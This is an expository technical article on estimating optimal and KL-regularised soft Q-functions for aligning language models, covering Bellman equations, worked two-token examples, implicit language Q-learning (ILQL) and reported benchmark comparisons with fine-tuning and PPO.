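# Estimating the Optimal Q-Function to Align Language Models

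## What a Q-function is for a language model

Q-functions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of copying correct answers. A Q-function gives the total reward to expect from taking a particular action in a particular situation and then choosing later actions by a specified rule. If that rule is the best possible one, the function is the optimal Q-function, written Q*.

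Large language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Pre-training on a large body of text teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which, but this is not enough to make it give the answers people want. Developers therefore add later stages of training, called alignment or more broadly post-training, that push the model towards answers with a high reward. Most of these methods adjust the token probabilities directly. Value-based methods first estimate how much reward each possible next token can still lead to, then turn those estimates into probabilities.

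### Text as a series of choices

Applying reinforcement learning to text requires defining the states, actions and rewards. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the usual definitions in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state $s$ is the prompt $x$ plus whatever the model has written so far. The action $a$ is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 entries for a model such as Llama-3. The policy $\pi(a|s)$, which gives every action a probability, is the language model itself. Each new token extends the text from $s$ to $sa$, and the process stops at a special end token or at a length limit. Researchers call this the token-level decision process.

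The reward is usually zero at every step but the last, when the finished response $y$ receives a score $r(x,y)$, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem or 0 for a wrong one. The response may involve several hundred token choices, and the score doesn't show which of them mattered. A Q-function is one way to use that score to evaluate each choice.

Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor to shrink later rewards. Yang and colleagues report that nearly everyone sets this factor to 1 for language models. If it were below 1 and the reward came only at the end, a long response would receive a lower discounted reward than an equally good short one. The formulas here omit the factor.

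### From human preferences to a reward

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code. It cannot check a summary or a piece of advice in the same way, and there developers fall back on human judgement. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such comparisons to scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap:

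$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the better response, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

A reward model is a network that estimates this score from a prompt and a response. Developers train it on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical method. This is logistic regression on reward differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes no comparison, so the data cannot determine that constant. A score of 3.1 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.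 This ambiguity is harmless for alignment, because the constant shifts all Q-values for the prompt equally and cancels out of the token probabilities.

The assumption that each response has a single score is harder to defend. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, because different qualities decide different comparisons. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Annotators also have different tastes, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the mix. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. These faults in the reward carry over even to a perfect estimate of Q*, because Q* is optimal only for that reward.

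### Q, V and the Bellman equation

Take any policy $\pi$ and an unfinished text $s$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward to expect if $\pi$ writes the rest. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward to expect if the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ writes the rest after that. Averaging Q over the policy's own token probabilities gives V:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The difference $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, known as the advantage, measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice.

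The Bellman equation links one step to the next. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state that follows:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

In robotics the expectation matters, since a motor command can have several outcomes. In plain text generation there is nothing to average over, because appending $a$ to $s$ gives $sa$ every time. If one also books the final score as the value of the finished text, so that $V(x,y)=r(x,y)$, the equation shrinks to

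$$Q^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(sa).$$

The Q-value of a token $a$ after a text $s$ is the value of the extended text $sa$. A network that estimates the value of unfinished texts is therefore also a Q-function, although it has to score $sa$ separately for each candidate $a$.

For the best possible policy, the average over tokens becomes a maximum: $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(sa)$ and $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. In a deterministic process, $V^*(s)$ is therefore the score of the best possible completion of $s$. This is an odd quantity for prose, because a bad opening can still be followed by a correction and a good ending if there is room. $Q^*$ is then as high for the bad opening as for a good one, however unlikely the model is to write the correction.

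The classic procedure for estimating Q* from data is Q-learning. For each observed state and token it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(sa,a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The target contains the current estimate, a practice called bootstrapping. (Some methods soften the maximum, for instance by expectile regression, an asymmetric least-squares fit.) Because the target uses a maximum, Q-learning can learn from texts that another writer produced. But combining bootstrapping, another writer's data and a neural network can make the estimates diverge. Reinforcement learning researchers call this combination the deadly triad. And when the reward comes only at the end of the text, each one-step update passes information about it back by only one token. Brown, Wells and colleagues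 (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, rejected one-step targets for language models for this reason and used targets that look many tokens ahead.

### The KL penalty and the soft optimal Q-function

Pursuing reward alone tends to end badly when the reward is a learned approximation: training finds strange texts that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge the model for straying from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before alignment training. The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

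$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}.$$

With $\beta>0$ as the strength of the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}\Big].$$

Brown and colleagues point out that penalizing each token gives the same total penalty as penalizing the whole response, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

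This objective has a closed-form solution, and the derivation is short. Work backwards from the end of the text. Suppose that for state $s$ and every next token $a$ one already knows the best achievable total from there on, counting the reward and all later KL charges. That total is the soft optimal Q-function, $Q^*_\beta(s,a)$, or soft Q*. It leaves out the charge for the token $a$ itself, since that charge depends on the probabilities still to be chosen at $s$. What remains is a problem about one next-token distribution:

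$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[Q^*_\beta(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}\Big].$$

Now define a candidate solution,

$$\pi^*_\beta(a|s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q^*_\beta(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q^*_\beta(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q^*_\beta(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)} + \beta\log Z(s)$. Put this into the sum, and the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

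$$\beta\log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)(s).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions agree, so $\pi^*_\beta$ is the unique best choice and $\beta\log Z(s)$ is the value it attains. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states this identity as a lemma and applies it step by step from the end of the text; *Advantage Matching* (2026) arrives at the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier. Collected together, the results are the soft Bellman equations and the policy that follows from them:

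$$Q^*_\beta(s,a) = V^*_\beta(sa),$$
$$V^*_\beta(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q^*_\beta(s,a)/\beta},$$
$$\pi^*_\beta(a|s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(Q^*_\beta(s,a)-V^*_\beta(s))/\beta}.$$

The aligned model multiplies each token's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the token's soft Q* value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A token with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

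The middle equation is a softened maximum, hence the name. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) observes that it becomes the ordinary maximum over the tokens the reference model can produce as $\beta$ approaches 0. Zhang shows that soft V* is at most $\beta H\log(1/p_{\min})$ below V*, where $H$ is the largest number of remaining tokens and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability the reference model gives to any allowed token. This guarantee is weak for text, since with 500 tokens remaining and a smallest probability of $10^{-8}$, it allows a gap of about $9{,}200\,\beta$.

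### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After A, any second token earns a reward of 0.6. After B, the reference model writes c with probability 0.1 and d with probability 0.9, where c earns a reward of 1 and d earns 0.

All the Q-functions give the first token A a value of 0.6, since nothing that follows can change the outcome, but they give B different values. If the reference model writes the rest, the expected reward is $0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times 0 = 0.1$. If the best possible policy writes the rest, it picks c and gets a reward of 1. The soft value depends on the penalty strength $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is $0.1\times\ln(0.1\,e^{10} + 0.9) \approx 0.77$, and at $\beta=1$ it is $\ln(0.1\,e + 0.9)\approx 0.16$.

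| First token | Q of the reference model | Q* | soft Q*, β = 0.1 | soft Q*, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.16 |

The figure of 0.77 is the reward minus a penalty for divergence. After B, the best regularised policy almost always writes c, so its reward is almost 1. Raising the probability of c from 0.1 to nearly 1 produces a divergence of 2.3, which at $\beta=0.1$ gives a penalty of 0.23.

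The choice of Q in the exponent matters. In the next table, $\beta=0.1$ and the first token is chosen with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$ for each version of Q. The second token is chosen the same way in all three cases, because every version equals the reward at the last token. Figures are rounded.

| Values in the exponent | Probability of B | Expected reward | KL charge | Net |
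|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference model unchanged) | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 |
| Q of the reference model | 0.01 | 0.603 | 0.067 | 0.536 |
| Q* | 0.98 | 0.992 | 0.286 | 0.706 |
| soft Q* | 0.85 | 0.938 | 0.220 | 0.717 |

Using the reference model's Q steers away from B, because it is calculated as if the reference model will write the second token, which it usually gets wrong. Using Q* favours B too heavily, because Q* ignores the divergence needed to make c likely. Q* collects the most reward and loses only when divergence counts, so a developer who did not care about divergence would have no reason to prefer soft Q*. Soft Q* is a different function for each penalty strength $\beta$. B has the higher soft value when $\beta$ is below about 0.18, and A has the higher soft value above that, including at $\beta=1$.

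### When something else writes part of the text

All this assumes that the model writes every token after the prompt. In a conversation, the text also includes the user's replies, and for a model that works as an agent, it includes search results or error messages. The model doesn't choose this text. When a reply follows a token, the next state $s'$ is $sa$ plus a reply that is uncertain in advance, so the Q-value averages over the possible replies: $Q^*_\beta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*_\beta(s')]$. The other two soft Bellman equations do not change. No averaging is needed for a tool whose output is fully determined by the text so far, such as a calculator.

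Zhang gives a minimal example of what goes wrong if one overlooks this. The model has only one action available, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. Every policy therefore has an expected reward of 0.5. Applying the softened maximum to the coin, as if its sides were tokens the model could choose, gives $\beta\log[(1+e^{1/\beta})/2]$, which is 0.93 at $\beta=0.1$. This value is too high because it assumes the model can bias the coin towards the reward of 1. Methods that compute soft Q* by averaging exponentiated rewards over the reference model's responses are therefore exact for single answers but too optimistic when the outcome also depends on other people or chance.

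### Where the values live

Pre-training yields a policy and no value estimates, so a value-based method has to put them somewhere.

One option is to make the Q-function a separate network and keep the language model frozen. At every step of generation, the method adds $Q/\beta$ to the reference model's log-probabilities and rescales, which applies the closed-form solution directly. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a 1-billion-parameter value network to steer a 70-billion-parameter model. The second network has to run whenever the language model generates text.

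Another possibility is to add a head, a small output layer on top of the language model's internal representation. A head can return the single number $V(s)$ or, if it is wider, $Q(s,a)$ for the whole vocabulary at once. Heads share most of their computation with the language model, so they add little computation of their own. Like a separate network, they require a further step, called policy extraction, to turn the values into token probabilities.

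The values can also live in the model's own logits, the raw token scores from which it computes its probabilities. Rearranging the closed-form solution gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)} = Q^*_\beta(s,a) - V^*_\beta(s),$$

so the optimal model's departure from its reference already encodes the soft advantage of every token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, went further and showed that the logits of any language model form an optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though possibly a badly behaved one. (Their Q includes the reference term; in the notation used here it equals $Q^*_\beta + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.) No extraction step remains, because the values and the policy are the same object. But adding a constant to all the logits at one state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities determine only differences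 between tokens. In the example above, they would show that B beats A by 0.17 without showing whether the values are 0.77 and 0.60 or 0.27 and 0.10.

Brown and colleagues add a value head $V_\theta$ to supply the missing level, so that $Q_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + V_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the trainable weights. Training starts from $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the policy begins with everything the model has learned about language. Fitting $Q_\theta$ by least squares also updates the policy, which therefore needs no separate objective.

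### Offline and online data

The estimates have to come from texts with rewards attached. In offline learning, the dataset is fixed, and whatever produced it (people, an older version of the model, or a different model) is the behaviour policy $\mu$. In online learning, the current policy writes new responses during training. Offline data can be reused and requires no new responses, but the learned policy may produce texts that are rare in the dataset, which is a problem of coverage. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that train a value function only on the reference model's responses, because the estimates may be accurate for those responses but wrong for the ones that steering produces.

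The source of the data also affects which Q-function a method learns. Averaging the rewards that followed a token in the dataset estimates $Q^\mu$, the value of letting the behaviour policy finish, which in general is neither Q* nor soft Q*. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard exercise in which the shortest path to a goal runs along a cliff. Q-learning learns the path along the edge because it estimates the value of acting without missteps, while a learner that estimates the value of its own behaviour, including occasional missteps, learns a longer route away from the cliff.

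### How policy-gradient methods differ

Most post-training does without optimal values. A policy-gradient method has the current model write responses and changes the weights $\theta$ so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a value function alongside the policy and uses it to estimate the advantage and so reduce noise in the gradient. The values are those of the current policy, so they change whenever it does, whereas Q* and soft Q* stay fixed throughout training. PPO also removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples several responses to a prompt, compares each reward with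 the group's average, and gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage.

Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value function now dominate, and give two reasons. Sampling many responses to one prompt is easy, which makes a learned baseline less necessary, and PPO's value network is typically as large as the language model, which doubles the memory. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, add that inaccurate value estimates make PPO unstable on long responses. This instability should concern anyone who proposes to rely on estimated values more heavily than PPO does.

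The two families overlap, however. Brown and colleagues proved that their least-squares updates to Q are equivalent to the updates of a modified PPO that penalises distance from the previous policy. In their 2025 experiments on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, Q-learning and ordinary PPO did about equally well on the regularised objective, using the same amount of compute per update. Language-model judges more often preferred the Q-learned model's answers. Their policies had about a billion parameters, far fewer than the systems for which PPO and GRPO became standard.

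## Learning Q-values offline with added value heads

The simplest way to get Q-values for a language model is to add a new output head and run Q-learning on a stored set of texts with rewards. Stored conversations are plentiful, and using them avoids training on live conversations with people, which is slow and expensive. But the maximum in Q-learning's target causes problems when the dataset is fixed. Implicit language Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, is designed mostly to address these problems.

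### The maximum over untested tokens

On a fixed dataset $D$, Q-learning trains a network $Q_\theta$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(r(s,a) + \max_{a'}\hat Q(sa,a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the target network, a copy of the Q-network whose weights slowly follow the original's, so that the target does not change abruptly at every update.

The prediction $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is for a token that occurs in the data, but the maximum is taken over the whole vocabulary, which for GPT-2 is about 50,000 tokens. The dataset typically contains only one continuation of any text longer than a few words. So at most positions, nearly all the values in the maximum are network outputs that have never been checked against a reward.

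Some of those numbers are too high by chance, and taking the maximum selects them. Suppose that every next token has a true value of 0.5 and that the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 50,000 such estimates will be about 0.92. Q-learning then uses 0.92 as the target for the preceding token. At the position before that, it takes the maximum over estimates that are already inflated, so the error can grow towards the start of the text. In online training, the model would soon write the overrated token, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate, but offline training provides no such correction.

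*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this fault extrapolation error and proposed restricting the learned policy to actions like those in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) measured how much the error hurt performance on Atari games, using data from a single behaviour policy. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the data, so simply imitating that policy would have worked better. The algorithms that did best also had the most stable value estimates.

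### An expectile instead of the maximum

One cure is to lower the values of unseen actions, and another is to keep the policy close to the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, instead removed unseen actions from the target altogether. They wanted the maximum over only those actions that the behaviour policy $\mu$ might take:

$$\max_{a':\ \mu(a'|s')>0} Q(s',a').$$

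To approximate it without listing the permitted actions, they trained a separate value function $V$ on the actions in the dataset, using an asymmetric squared error:

$$L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases}\tau u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0\\ (1-\tau)u^2 & \text{if } u<0\end{cases} \qquad\text{with } u = \hat Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The $V(s)$ that minimises this loss is the $\tau$-expectile of the Q-values. At $\tau=0.5$, the loss weights Q-values above and below $V(s)$ equally, so the result is the mean. When $\tau$ is above 0.5, the loss gives more weight to a Q-value above $V(s)$ than to one equally far below it.

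The two-token example from the previous section shows the effect. After the first token B, the data contain c, worth 1, in 10% of cases and d, worth 0, in the other 90%. The loss is smallest where the two pulls balance:

$$\tau\times 0.1\,(1-V) = (1-\tau)\times 0.9\,V.$$

At $\tau = 0.7$ this becomes $0.07(1-V)=0.27V$, so $V\approx 0.21$. At $\tau = 0.9$ it becomes $0.09(1-V)=0.09V$, so $V=0.5$. The mean is 0.1 and the true maximum is 1. With two possible outcomes, as here, the expectile multiplies the odds of the good result by $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which is about 2.3 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$.

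Kostrikov and colleagues proved that the expectile of a bounded quantity approaches its largest possible value as $\tau$ approaches 1, and that $V$ never exceeds the best Q* among the actions in the data. But at realistic settings, the estimate can stay well short of that limit. The first token A has a value of 0.6, so B ranks above it only when $\tau$ exceeds about 0.93. A rare good continuation therefore needs a very high $\tau$, which makes the fit depend on a handful of favourable samples. In an ablation outside language, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting the expectile level too high cut implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2%.

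A Bellman target may be high because the action was good or because the user happened to reply helpfully. Applying the expectile loss directly to this target would therefore overvalue actions that happened to be followed by helpful replies. To avoid this, implicit Q-learning trains $V$ separately, taking the expectile over actions only. It then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r(s,a)+V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the replies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the method as proof that offline learning can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions.

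For long texts, the argument also assumes that the network treats similar texts alike, which no theorem about expectiles guarantees. If a text appears only once in the dataset, only one token follows it, and the expectile of one value is that value. Any optimism about better continuations must therefore come from what the network learned from similar texts.

### Implicit language Q-learning

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) adapted the procedure to language models in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, calling it ILQL. They used GPT-2 small, a then three-year-old model with 124 million parameters, and trained three networks of that size.

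The first network is an ordinary language model, fine-tuned to imitate whoever wrote the dataset. This model, $\hat\mu$, approximates the behaviour policy. The second network has three heads. One returns $V(s)$, and the other two each return a Q-value for every token in the vocabulary. The third network is the target network for the second. Its estimate $\hat Q$ is the smaller of its two heads' Q-values, which offsets some of the remaining upward bias.

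For each token in a stored text, the training loss has two parts:

$$\big(r_t + V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)^2 \;+\; L_\tau\big(\hat Q(s_t,a_t) - V_\theta(s_t)\big).$$

The squared term moves the Q-value of the observed token towards the reward plus the value of the next state. The expectile term moves $V$ towards the better Q-values. Neither contains a maximum over the vocabulary, and neither requires the model to generate text during training. Because a transformer computes predictions for all positions at once, a single pass updates every token in a conversation. (Snell and colleagues also applied a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 tokens away counts for about 37% of its size.)

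The untested tokens return when the model has to write. Generation needs a Q-value for every candidate, and $\hat\mu$ gives a small probability even to tokens that would never occur in the data. An inflated Q-value can lift such a token to the top. ILQL therefore adds a conservatism term, borrowed from an earlier method called conservative Q-learning (CQL):

$$-\alpha\log\frac{e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

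This term is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary language-model training, with Q-values in place of logits. Its gradient raises the Q-value of the observed token and lowers the others, most strongly those that are already high. The squared error limits how far the Q-value of an observed token can move, but nothing counteracts the decrease for tokens that never appear, so their Q-values stop estimating reward and only discourage choosing those tokens. The term also raises the Q-values of common tokens relative to rare ones, whatever their reward. Snell and colleagues set its weight $\alpha$ by hand, at 1 for dialogue about images, 0.25 for Reddit comments and 0.0001 for the word game Wordle, and report that the choice mattered little.

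Policy extraction needs no further training. ILQL adds the scaled advantage to the log-probabilities of the behaviour model and rescales:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \hat\mu(a|s)\,e^{(Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s))/\beta}.$$

$V_\theta(s)$ cancels because it is the same for all tokens. The formula resembles the closed-form solution for the KL penalty, but its base is the behaviour model instead of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and its exponent contains an approximation to Q* instead of soft Q*. The expectile lowers this approximation, and the conservatism term alters it. ILQL therefore does not solve the KL-regularised problem exactly for any $\beta$. In practice, developers can adjust $\beta$ after training. Snell and colleagues mostly tried values between 0.06 and 0.25, and also tried a greedy version that ignored $\hat\mu$.

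The original implicit Q-learning extracted its policy differently, by training a new one on the dataset and weighting each action by its exponentiated advantage. Snell and colleagues found this unstable for language models. With the same value function, it scored -5.96 on their main dialogue test, compared with -5.57 for ILQL's method of adding advantages to the logits, and its scores varied about six times as much across settings. ILQL's approach needs extra computation because two transformers have to run during generation, and training took about twice as long as supervised fine-tuning.

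### One round of improvement or several

A much simpler procedure, Monte Carlo regression, estimates $Q^\mu$ by fitting a network to the total reward that followed each token in the data. Steering towards tokens with a high $Q^\mu$ gives a better policy than $\mu$. In reinforcement learning, this is called a single step of policy improvement, because $Q^\mu$ is the expected reward if $\mu$ makes all the later choices. A second step would estimate the values of the improved policy and use them to improve it again. ILQL includes many such steps in its training, since each update of $V$ estimates the reward from better-than-average later choices.

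Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews. Positive reviews tend to begin "The movie was" and negative ones "The movie wasn't", but the most positive reviews of all also begin "The movie wasn't". A single-step method sees a low average after "wasn't" and avoids it. A multi-step method can find that the right continuation makes "wasn't" the better start. This is the two-token example again, with A as "was" and B as "wasn't": $Q^\mu$ gives B a value of 0.1 and Q* gives it 1. It also shows how much depends on the settings. The levels of $\tau$ that Snell and colleagues tried went up to 0.9, at which B would still have lost to A. (In a longer text the optimism accumulates, because every token adds another expectile, so a moderate $\tau$ can achieve more than it does here.)

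Filtering can also solve the film example. The combination of B and c has the highest reward and makes up 5% of the texts, so fine-tuning on the top 5% alone would teach the model to write only that combination. This works because the reward doesn't depend on chance. When a user's replies or a noisy rater affect the score, the top 5% includes texts that scored well by luck, so a method that averages over outcomes has an advantage.

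To test the argument, Snell and colleagues built a dataset of games of Wordle, in which a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each one which letters were right. They mixed games from three artificial players. A strong player supplied 9% of the data, and a mediocre player supplied 45.5%. The remaining 45.5% came from a saboteur that copied the strong player's first two guesses and then repeated them. As a result, only about one in six games with the strong opening continued well, and the average outcome after that opening was poor. As predicted, ILQL's Q-values more often favoured the strong player's moves, while the single-step values favoured the mediocre player's.

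That result shows that the mechanism works on data designed to require it. Snell and colleagues also used 214,930 real games that people had posted on Twitter. The posts show only the coloured feedback, so the researchers filled in words that matched it. With a reward of -1 per wrong guess, imitating all the games scored -2.61, imitating the best games -2.38, single-step values -2.23 and ILQL -2.13. Most of the gain came from using values at all, and the additional rounds of improvement saved another tenth of a guess.

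### What ILQL achieved in 2022

The main dialogue experiment used Visual Dialogue, in which one model asks questions about a hidden image and another answers. The questioner loses one point for every turn until a separate model can pick out the image well enough from the conversation. Two harsher versions subtract two more points for uninformative answers. The first penalizes a bare "yes" or "no", and the second, the conservative version, penalizes any answer containing a phrase from a longer list. Because these penalties depend on the answer, the questioner has to predict how the other model will respond.

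| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Conservative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all data | -5.25 | -10.85 | -15.16 |
| Fine-tuning on the best data | -5.07 | -7.48 | -9.13 |
| Single-step values | -5.14 | -5.91 | -7.63 |
| ILQL | -5.21 | -5.57 | -6.57 |

ILQL gained nothing on the standard reward. The human questioners were already close to optimal, and the four scores span only 0.18, with a reported error of about 0.13 on each. Because people ask many yes/no questions, the same data was poor under the penalties, and the value-based methods scored far above imitation. ILQL's lead over the single-step version was 0.34 with the plain penalty, which is modest next to errors of 0.13 and 0.14, and about 1.1 with the conservative one. The comparison also slightly favoured ILQL, because Snell and colleagues reported each method's best setting after trying twelve combinations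 for ILQL but only three for the single-step method.

In an ablation on the yes/no task that bears on overestimation, Snell and colleagues kept the architecture and the conservatism term but put the maximum over all tokens back into the target. The score fell from -5.57 to -7.32, below the single-step method, and varied about four times as much across settings. This suggests that several rounds of improvement with an unreliable maximum are worse than one round without it. A sentence-level ILQL, which chooses among whole sentences instead of tokens, did no better than the token-level version, scoring -5.89 and taking 22 seconds per dialogue instead of 5.

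On Reddit the task was to write one comment. An automatic filter gave non-toxic comments 0, moderately toxic ones -5 and highly toxic ones -10. ILQL and the single-step method both scored 0.0, against -0.74 for fine-tuning on non-toxic comments only and -3.51 for fine-tuning on all comments. Learning from toxic examples helped, because a model trained only on non-toxic comments gets no signal about what to avoid. Several rounds of improvement did not help, since one round already reached the maximum score. When the rewards came from real upvotes, though, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 and the single-step method 6.23, below the 7.06 of filtered fine-tuning.

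Snell and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ raised the reward but made the comments less varied and less interesting. Human raters judged the comments written at $\beta=0.25$ more diverse than those at $\beta\approx0.03$ in 282 of 289 comparisons.

### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

Other groups soon tested ILQL on their own tasks. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, trained small models to suggest replies for customer-service and booking agents. A reply earned a reward of 1 if its meaning was close enough to that of the human agent's reply, and 0 otherwise. On the customer-service data, an 82-million-parameter model fine-tuned on the original conversations succeeded 27.6% of the time. Further fine-tuning on its own successful samples raised this to 30.7%. A decision transformer, which trains on replies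 labelled with their reward and is given the "high reward" label when generating, reached 32.1%.

Sodhi and colleagues count both of these methods as offline reinforcement learning, which they conclude clearly improves on supervised training. Yet both methods use the ordinary supervised loss, and neither learns a Q-function. The researchers used ILQL only to rank replies written by the base model, because it had worked better at ranking replies than at generating them. On the customer-service data, it raised success from 25.1% to 28.5%, the best result of any ranker. On conversations about cinema tickets, it reached 43.9%, and the decision transformer reached 44.2%. The experiment thus supports using ILQL's values to judge finished replies, but it includes no score for using them to steer generation token by token.

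Selecting good texts should do about as well here as estimating values with Q-learning, for two reasons. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that writing a reply resembles walking down a tree, where two different texts never lead back to the same state, so there are no good halves of bad texts to join together. Their task also ends after one reply, so lucky responses from the user can't affect the outcome.

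*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) is a broader benchmark of eight multi-turn tasks. Two of them have an easier version, where the player can see its position, and a harder one, where it cannot. Each task has a fixed dataset and a simulator that plays the other side. The scores below are scaled so that the worst possible return is 0, the dataset's average is 50 and the best is 100. All the trained models were versions of GPT-2. PPO was the only method shown that could train against the simulator.

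| Task | Fine-tuning, all data | Fine-tuning, best data | Monte Carlo values | ILQL | Online PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |
| House navigation, position shown | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| House navigation, position hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
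| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL is far ahead in the mazes because Q-learning can join partial paths into a full route, which imitation cannot do. The designers divided the maze into three parts and kept each recorded path inside one of them, so no path in the dataset leads from the start to the goal. But Monte Carlo regression beats ILQL in all three conversational tasks at the bottom, and on Car Dealer, a sales negotiation, ILQL also loses to fine-tuning on the best data, 46.3 to 54.8.

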